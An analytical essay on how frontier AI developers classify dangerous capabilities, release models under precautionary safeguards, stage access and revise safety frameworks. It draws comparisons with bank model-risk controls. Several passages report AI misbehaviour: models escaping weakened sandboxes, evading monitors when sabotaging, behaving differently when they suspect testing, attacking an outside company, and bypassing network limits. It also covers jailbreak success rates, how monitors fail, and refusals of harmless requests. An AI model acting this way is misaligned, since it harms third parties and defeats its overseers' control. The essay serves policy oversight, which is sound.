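ChatGPT agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not put at this level, so the scores alone don't explain the higher classification. OpenAI may have worried more about a model that could act for its user, or may have become less confident that models scoring this well were safe. The classification changed OpenAI's argument for releasing the model, which now depended on the safeguards working rather than on the model being unable to help someone cause harm. *Risky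 Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold. It based this on internal tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments. A model reaches that level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

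Before it had a firmer answer, OpenAI tightened network access, strengthened the protection of Astra's weights, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold.

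Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was weaker evidence than it looked, because the model's training data probably included some of the answers. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on that test, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

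OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

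This is good evidence that the capability is present, though it doesn't fully match the threshold's wording. The first condition mentions "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successful expert-supervised attacks on two. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI may still have been cautious when it moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets". That seems sensible, because requiring many more successful attacks would have delayed the classification without making the browser attack any less serious.

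For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist misuse, added a monitor that can stop the model's unauthorised actions, and limited access to its most advanced cyber skills. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In biology, OpenAI's evidence on Astra was much less direct. It used four tests for the High threshold:

| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
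|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds the indicative score on three tests if refusals count as correct, but on only two if they don't. The difference is the multiple-choice test, where its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Astra answered 38 of the other 44 questions correctly (86%), so it probably has the knowledge being tested. However, OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be too easy for current models, and is considering retiring both. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

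### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic now judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them. This definition is close to the one applied to Opus 4. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

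In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 in September, and the classifications of the other two models make it very likely that it also has CB-1 capabilities. They are a poorer guide to whether it has CB-2 capabilities, because a more capable model can cross a threshold that an earlier one did not.

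Anthropic's hardest published judgement of this kind was about Mythos 5 in June. The company decided the model was below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had recently changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saved a moderately resourced team months of work without replacing its best scientist might have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

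### When precaution is worth its cost

Stricter safeguards are worth adopting if the probability that the model is above the threshold, multiplied by the harm it would then cause and the share of that harm the safeguards would avert, exceeds the cost of the safeguards:

probability × harm × share averted > cost

Suppose a model above the threshold would cause 1,000 units of harm, and safeguards would prevent 60% of that harm but impose a burden of 20 units. Their expected benefit exceeds the burden if the probability that the model is above the threshold is more than 20 ÷ (1,000 × 0.6), or about 3.3%. A developer could therefore think its model is 95% likely to be below the threshold and still have good reason to adopt the safeguards.

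The break-even probability rises quickly if the safeguards are weaker than the developer assumed:

| Share of harm averted | Break-even probability |
|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 100% |

At a probability of 5%, the original safeguards avert an expected harm of 30 for a cost of 20. If they avert only half as much as the developer thought, the benefit falls to 15, which is less than the cost. But the developer could also wait, an option the formula leaves out, so this result does not justify releasing the model unprotected.

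Without safeguards, the expected harm at a 5% probability is 50. With the original safeguards, the remaining harm is 20 and the safeguards cost 20, for a total of 40. If postponing the release cost 35 and prevented the harm entirely, it would be better than releasing the model with or without safeguards. A precautionary classification can therefore be correct even if the model should not be released.

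The share of harm that the safeguards avert is hard to estimate. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse. The share of harm averted could be lower, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request. It could also be higher, because OpenAI expects attackers to need repeated help with many steps, so one useful answer may not get them far. Monitoring may also have become less reliable, since Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

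The drawback of stricter safeguards is easier to observe. Astra refused 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers send some legitimate biology questions to the less capable Opus 5. It accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. If the harm in the example is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.33%, so even slight doubt justifies the safeguards.

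Banks make a similar choice when they add a margin to an uncertain model's predicted losses, as Tarn Bank did for its used-car loans. Tarn could adjust the size of its margin, and within months its validators had replaced the initial guess with an estimate. An AI developer usually has to choose between two levels of safeguards, and it hopes never to observe the harm it is guarding against. If no attack happens, it may not know whether the safeguards stopped one or nobody tried. The bank also bears the burden of its own caution, whereas an AI developer's caution partly burdens others, such as a biologist who can't get an answer.

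### Does precaution replace measurement?

Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether they are necessary. In the example above, a test would change the developer's decision only if it showed that the model was below the threshold, in which case the developer could remove the safeguards and save 20. If the developer thought the model had a 5% chance of being above the threshold, a perfect test would be worth 19 (95% of 20). If the developer thought the chance was 90%, the test would be worth only 2.

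OpenAI could reply that it still tests its models and has moved some of the effort to the next threshold, where the results would change what it has to do. For Astra, it added three new tests of Critical biological capability, all based on unpublished experimental data, and kept one older test. Astra scored below the indicative level on all four. The older test, for example, asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus shell will package, and Astra scored 0.528 against an indicative level of 0.600.

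This is a reasonable use of limited time, but the new tests can't support many conclusions yet. OpenAI says it is difficult to set levels for the three new tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests they replace also had problems. In one, some earlier checkpoints inferred the number of correct answers from a label left in the test environment. Astra scored zero on that test, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6%, but it would be rash to conclude that Astra has less knowledge of proteins.

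### A precaution that becomes the default

OpenAI's wording suggests that a precaution can easily become routine. The GPT-5 system card repeats, almost word for word, OpenAI's earlier statement about the lack of definitive evidence for ChatGPT agent. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the smaller models in Astra's family, are also High in both. The biology classification was still precautionary nearly fourteen months after ChatGPT agent.

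Both companies have left open the possibility of reversing their decisions. Anthropic reserved the right to switch off the ASL-3 measures for Opus 4, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies could change its view of Astra. Neither statement sets a date for a decision, and in a bank's exception register, an entry without one would keep getting renewed.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a bank with an open exception is using a model that has been checked less than its rules require, while a developer that keeps a precaution in place is giving the public more protection than it may need. The default may also have become correct since then. *Section 2*, from the same notes on Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, since its information could save even experts substantial time.

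If "High" covers every model from a doubtful case in 2025 to one far over the threshold, customers and regulators can't tell from the label how much depends on the safeguards. A developer could fix this fairly easily by stating for each model whether the evidence shows that it is above the threshold or only fails to show that it is below, and by setting a date to review that judgement.

### Doubt at the highest threshold

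Developers can adopt stricter safeguards as a precaution most easily when those safeguards already exist. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them for Opus 4. When OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, it still had to strengthen and test many of the safeguards, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime.

The same problem could arise in biology. OpenAI wrote in September that it was beginning to prepare for a model at the Critical biological level and was still considering which safeguards to use. If tests of its next model are inconclusive before that work is done, OpenAI won't have the stricter safeguards ready to apply, and it would have to restrict the model more severely or withhold it. Once a model is at Critical, the framework has no higher level whose safeguards OpenAI could adopt.

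Anthropic adopted the higher safeguards for Opus 4 because of doubt about the lower threshold, but it judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 even though it was also unsure about that model. In the earlier *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

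Since February, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic also released Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, with extra biology safeguards even though it had placed the model below CB-2. For most users, those safeguards matter more than the classification. But a judgement about overall risk depends more on the people making it, whereas the old rule for Opus 4 specified what would happen if the tests were inconclusive.

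A developer can sometimes reduce the doubt by making the model less capable in the dangerous area. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes the model's weaker skills in cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. This also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems or study diseases, but unlike a filter around the model, it makes the model less dangerous even if someone steals the weights.

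## Access limits and monitoring in place of a finished review

A developer that hasn't finished its review, or whose stricter safeguards aren't ready, can still release a model to a small group or with some functions switched off. Developers did this several times in the first five months of 2026. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study of 375 model releases, lists GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind as models that only selected organisations could use in that period. Staged access and monitoring can both work as compensating controls, but neither does so automatically.

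### What a compensating control must do

A control used in place of a missing check has to reduce the same risk that the check covers. Northfell never repeated its cyber tests on the final version of N5, so a stricter biology filter would not help. Switching off N5's ability to run code might help, because it would make the model less useful in a cyberattack whatever the tests would have shown.

The control also has to work from the first day. If Northfell launches N5 and starts reviewing accounts two weeks later, attackers can use the model unmonitored for those two weeks, and Northfell can't take back the answers they received.

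Northfell also has to test the control, or it will have replaced one unfinished check with another. An engineer can confirm in a minute that image uploads are off, but finding out whether a new image filter catches disguised requests could take weeks. A simple control that can be tested quickly is therefore often better when the review is due to finish soon.

Finally, the control should end on a date or when a particular event happens, such as the filter blocking 95% of an agreed set of test requests. People could disagree about whether a filter is "good enough," so that wouldn't work as a condition. Northfell should also set a date, so that somebody reviews the limit if the filter never reaches 95%.

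### Bank controls and their AI equivalents

AI developers have their own versions of the two controls that the Federal Reserve and the other US supervisors suggest for an unvalidated bank model.

| Bank control | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Vetted users only | Users may share their access or lose it to thieves |
| Limits on use | Functions withheld | Legitimate users lose them too |
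| Limits on use | Filters on requests and answers | Attackers can rephrase a request |
| Limits on use | Caps on how much each user can ask | One good answer may be enough |
| Closer monitoring | Review of accounts and conversations | The user already has the answer |

Anthropic's current models combine several of these measures. Claude Fable 5.2 is the version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. When it blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business customers whom Anthropic has not vetted for cyber work can still use Mythos inside a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, but they cannot make arbitrary requests of it.

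Anthropic also keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to monitor them for safety, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). If an attack were discovered after that, reviewers might no longer have the relevant conversations.

### Four staged releases in 2026

All four of these releases were conditional approvals, though not necessarily exceptions.

| Release | What was withheld, and from whom | Who set the limit | What widened access |
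|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The whole model, from everyone but security partners | Anthropic | New safeguards, released with Fable 5 in June |
| GPT-5.6 preview | The whole model, from everyone but trusted partners | OpenAI, at the US government's request | General launch in July |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Advanced cyber functions, from most users | OpenAI | Vetting of customers for GPT-6 Cyber in November |
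| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | The whole model, from everyone outside Google but some security partners | Google | Release to paying users on 13 October |

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. It did not yet have the safeguards for a public release, but it published a 244-page model card describing the model's risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without putting the model on sale.

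Anthropic said it did not plan to release the preview to the public. Before offering any model that capable widely, it wanted to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the plan on his blog, thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. Testing the safeguards on a weaker model was sensible, but "progress" is too vague for an outsider to tell when Anthropic had made enough.

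Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that about two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave Claude Mythos 5 to existing users of the preview. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Mythos 5 was at least as capable as the preview, and Fable 5's filters sent cybersecurity, biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously limited who could use such a model, but now made one generally available and restricted what most people could do with it.

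A US export order soon disrupted this arrangement, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. An organisation could therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to how carefully it used the model.

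Giving defenders a head start may well have been worthwhile. Some partners reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). But the partners counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. An attacker who later gets a similar model could still exploit any flaw that a partner has found but not fixed.

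At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners before launching the model in July. A government may know of threats that a developer does not, and it has no product to sell. But customers can judge such a limit only if someone explains which risk it addressed and what changed before the launch.

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, then released it without some of its functions. Most customers lose little this way, but OpenAI has to separate dangerous cyber requests from ordinary programming. After GPT-6 Cyber launched in November, users still had to be vetted to access the most advanced cyber skills.

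Google's restricted release of Argon lasted 13 days. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that only members of Google's Fairwind Program could use the model outside the company. Fairwind had more than 650 members, but only some received Argon, according to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give access only to their security teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or resell it. In return, those with Argon got a version without its cyber guardrails.

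Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date, according to Kanchwala in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Meanwhile, it adjusted the guardrails with feedback from early testers. Defenders can show Google which legitimate tasks a filter should allow, but they are less useful for checking whether it stops attackers, especially if they use a version without the filter. Internal and external red teams tested the safeguards for that purpose, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

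On 13 October Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called it "now available for everyone", but free Gemini users still could not get it (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Anthropic similarly describes Fable as available to "all users", although its free plan does not include it. Charging for a model makes it more expensive to open a new account after a ban, but it is not a safety check.

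Anthropic has continued to widen access to Mythos by vetting more organisations. In October it introduced three levels of access for security teams (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). On 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, which must meet extra eligibility rules. At the start of December, the public still could not use Mythos without its cyber and biology safeguards.

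### Testing the safeguards

A filter can fail because it doesn't detect a type of request it should block, or because an attacker disguises a request it would normally detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates these separately, as coverage and adversarial robustness. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Astra refused 91.5% of one set of cyber jailbreaks and 82.9% of SecureBio's biology requests, which suggests that current safeguards are useful but still let some requests through. Neither figure measures how much real misuse OpenAI prevents.

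The number of requests a filter blocks is even harder to interpret. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. If the old filter blocked 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, the new one would block 450 in total. The 550 requests it no longer blocks may all be harmless, which would be a clear improvement, or 55 of them may be harmful. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which may be true, but the fall in blocks isn't evidence for it.

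### How much a second layer adds

Each control misses some misuse, so developers use several. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this "defence-in-depth". A second layer helps only when it catches misuse that the first one misses.

Suppose Northfell has two controls on N5, and each stops 90% of misuse. If they fail independently, the second stops 90% of the 10% that gets past the first, so only 1% gets through. If one weakness defeats both, the second control adds nothing and 10% gets through. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 10 would succeed in the first case and 100 in the second.

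Most real pairs of controls probably fall somewhere between these extremes:

| Share of the first control's failures that also beat the second | Misuse that gets through |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 100% | 10% |

Northfell can estimate the first column by collecting the requests that get past one control and trying them on the other. If it tests each control separately and multiplies the results, it assumes that the controls fail independently without checking whether they do.

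Two filters that use the same AI model and the same training examples are likely to share weaknesses, so a weaker control of a different kind may stop more of the remaining misuse than another strong filter would. Northfell's first filter misses 10% of misuse. If 80% of those requests also beat a similar second filter, 8% of misuse gets through. If Northfell replaces the second filter with checks on who its users are, and these stop only half of all misuse, 5% gets through, provided the attackers who pass the checks are no better than others at beating the first filter.

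In SR 26-2, US bank supervisors expect a bank to assess its model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models can go wrong at once if they rely on the same assumptions, data or methods.

Account bans limit how often an attacker can try. Against a filter that stops 90% of attempts, an attacker with 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. If Northfell closes the account after the third block, the chance falls to 27% (1 − 0.9³). But an attacker who can open four accounts has a 72% chance, so bans work much better if Northfell checks who is opening the accounts.

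### The model's own conduct

Vetting, filters and bans mostly control what users do. They don't help much if an honest user gives the model an ordinary task and the model does something dangerous to complete it.

Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios to see how often they would escape a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often the models would escape in ordinary work.

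The organisations that Anthropic trusted with Mythos in June received the version that escaped most often, and vetting their staff would not have changed that. The improvement since then may be smaller than it looks, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

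Controls for this risk have to act on the model. A customer can limit which systems it can access or require a person to approve certain actions. Google says separate monitors watch Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it when it goes beyond what the user intended. Such monitoring addresses the right risk, but it works only if the monitors have something to read, and many of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in the UK institute's tests.

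### Leaked access and unread alerts

Developers often apply fewer safeguards to trusted users than to the public. For partners using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block it, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary based on the model's system card. This makes sense for a security team whose normal work looks like an attack. But someone who stole that team's login would bypass the vetting, leaving monitoring as the only safeguard.

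The chance of a leak grows with the number of members. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others. A programme with 50 members would have about a 40% chance of at least one leak that year, and a programme with 650 members, like Fairwind, would almost certainly have one. Rules such as Google's ban on sharing reduce the chance for each member but can't bring it to zero, so the developer also needs a way to notice when an account's activity changes.

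Monitoring depends on somebody reading the alerts. Suppose N5 receives a million requests a day during a restricted preview, and ten are harmful. The monitor flags nine of those ten and 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000 false alarms. Northfell has 20 reviewers who can each check 100 alerts a day, so they can read every alert.

Northfell then opens N5 to the public, and traffic grows tenfold with the same share of misuse. The monitor now produces about 10,090 alerts a day, and the same 20 people can read only a fifth of them. The monitor still flags 90% of the misuse, but reviewers see only about 18% of the misuse unless Northfell can rank the alerts by severity. Northfell would need about 100 reviewers to keep the protection it had during the preview, and it should have them before it widens access.

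## Safeguards missing, disputed or promised for later

Staged access and monitoring can substitute for a missing safeguard only if the developer accepts that the safeguard is required. In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed about whether a safeguard was required.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Earlier models had each failed at least one of three cyber tests, but this one passed them all. In one test, it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was above the High threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it was.

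OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself, before the company's staff use a model rated High for cyber capability on a large scale. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released such a model without these safeguards. California's SB 53 law had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

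OpenAI denied the claim. It had already written in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

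Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since the company's previous, less advanced model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

### Which reading is better

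OpenAI's reading makes sense as a description of the danger. A model that can break into OpenAI's systems but loses track of its plan after an hour is less worrying than one that can pursue the plan for a week.

OpenAI's argument that the requirement depends on a model's long-range autonomy is weaker as a reading of the rule. OpenAI accepted that people could read the requirement as applying whatever the model's autonomy, and the Midas Project and Calvin did read it that way. OpenAI could also hardly measure long-range autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) placed it among OpenAI's "research categories", for which the company was still developing tests. Ten months later, OpenAI still had no robust test or threshold for autonomy and used stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line.

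OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cyber ability and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule that out, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of the necessary autonomy. If it had applied the cyber standard to autonomy, it would have struggled to rule that out too. It wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding shows that the model could carry out a long sabotage campaign alone, but both make it harder to rule out.

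Apollo Research found little covert deception, which was some evidence that the model wouldn't attempt sabotage. But when told to sabotage AI research in Apollo's tests, the model had a mean score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability, as OpenAI's main argument was.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not have been enough for a formal Safeguards Report on internal risks. If the Midas Project is right about the rule, OpenAI proceeded without a required safeguard and never recorded this as an exception. The exception would have begun when staff started using the model on a large scale, perhaps before the launch, and delaying the public release would not have ended it.

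The Midas Project probably had the better reading of the text, though OpenAI may have had the more sensible rule in mind. In that case, a company should change the text before relying on the new meaning, or record an exception under the old one. Whether OpenAI also broke the law is a separate question, and penalties could run into millions of dollars. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

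### Clauses that let a framework relax

OpenAI's framework also explicitly allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

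The announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether it was made. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Once a rival has released an unprotected model, attackers already have it, so a second may add little harm. And if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard counts as more protective. The least careful developer can therefore set the standard for the others. The ECB would be unlikely to let a bank drop its margin of conservatism because a competitor never had one.

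In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had sufficiently robust safety measures, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. If it could not apply the required ASL-3 measures at once, it had to use a temporary solution, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

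In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own launches. Under that policy, he delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which showed the model to be less powerful than feared. The delay did Anthropic little harm, but following the policy would have been harder if the model had been above the threshold.

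A year later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Both companies thus gave themselves more freedom to release models, but OpenAI has to announce when it uses its clause. Anthropic has no exception to announce, because going ahead without adequate safeguards no longer breaks a pledge. The new policy added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, but these set goals rather than conditions of release, so Anthropic can miss them and still launch a model.

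Anthropic and OpenAI have both been revising these policies. Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by May. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Rules changed close to a release

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. A year later it reworded its CB-2 weapons threshold, then judged in June that Mythos 5 was below it. OpenAI published its explanation of the autonomy condition in the system card for the model that benefited from it.

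A company can have good reasons to revise a rule shortly before a launch. It often discovers a rule's flaws when it first applies it, and a requirement written two years before the model existed may well be poorly suited to it. But the people revising the rule at that point know which wording would let the launch go ahead, and this may influence them more than they notice.

A simple precaution is to assess the model under both the old and new wording of CB-2 and publish both results. If Mythos 5 would also have been below CB-2 under the old wording, the change made no difference to that release. If it would have been above, Anthropic could still defend the new wording, but readers would know what the change had allowed. JPMorgan's case shows why this matters, because the bank got back under its limit by adopting a new value-at-risk model without changing its positions.

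Late changes can also make rules stricter. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it set higher requirements for them, and restarted the largest on 28 August (OpenAI). Amelia Glaese, who leads its safety research, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Such a change invites less suspicion than one that loosens the rules, because it gives the company more work.

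### Fixing it after launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with known weaknesses in its cyber safeguards. It had asked outside experts to find universal jailbreaks, which here meant methods that worked on all six sample requests. In 1,375 hours, they found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" and said they "will be remediated".

In a second exercise, testers found 132 cases in which the filter should have blocked something and did not. OpenAI concluded from the two exercises that the filter needed hardening but took a lot of effort to beat. Testers averaged 229 hours of work per complete jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Given up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. The institute's test is not directly comparable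 with OpenAI's, but OpenAI had itself noticed that skilled groups worked faster, so the average is a poor guide to how long the most worrying attackers would need.

Launching anyway may have been reasonable. OpenAI had other safeguards, including account bans, and a company that waited until nobody could find a jailbreak might never release anything. The decision resembled a conditional approval, except that OpenAI set no date for the fix. JPMorgan's model reviewers, by contrast, required automation by the time the new model came into use, but nobody checked whether this happened.

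Here are some of the promises that the two companies made in 2026, with a way to check each one:

| Promise | Due | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: repair the jailbreaks found in GPT-5.3-Codex | No date given | Repeat the attacks on the current product |
| OpenAI: state the autonomy condition explicitly | "Future versions" of the framework | Read the next version |
| OpenAI: improve monitoring of internal use | No date given | Ask outside evaluators to test it |
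| Anthropic: delay the start of its next large training run | January 2027 | Inspect the company's training records |
| Anthropic: wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | After each such model | Inspect logs of internal use |

The second promise is the easiest to check and should have been the easiest to keep. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, applies to internal models "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight (OpenAI). That phrase gives the company plenty of discretion and doesn't settle which High cyber models need misalignment safeguards.

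By September, OpenAI was monitoring everything its new model wrote and did in internal use, including its reasoning, and had added an alignment test that could block internal use altogether (OpenAI). These improvements came after the July attack, so the company had weaker protection than it wanted for at least part of the time in between.

A new safeguard can work and still leave a delay. On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. The control fixes the technical part of the delay, but someone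 still has to give the order.

The ECB set Belfius a deadline for its new credit risk models and fined the bank for missing it. An AI developer that simply promises to fix something has normally set the task itself and also decides when it is finished.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

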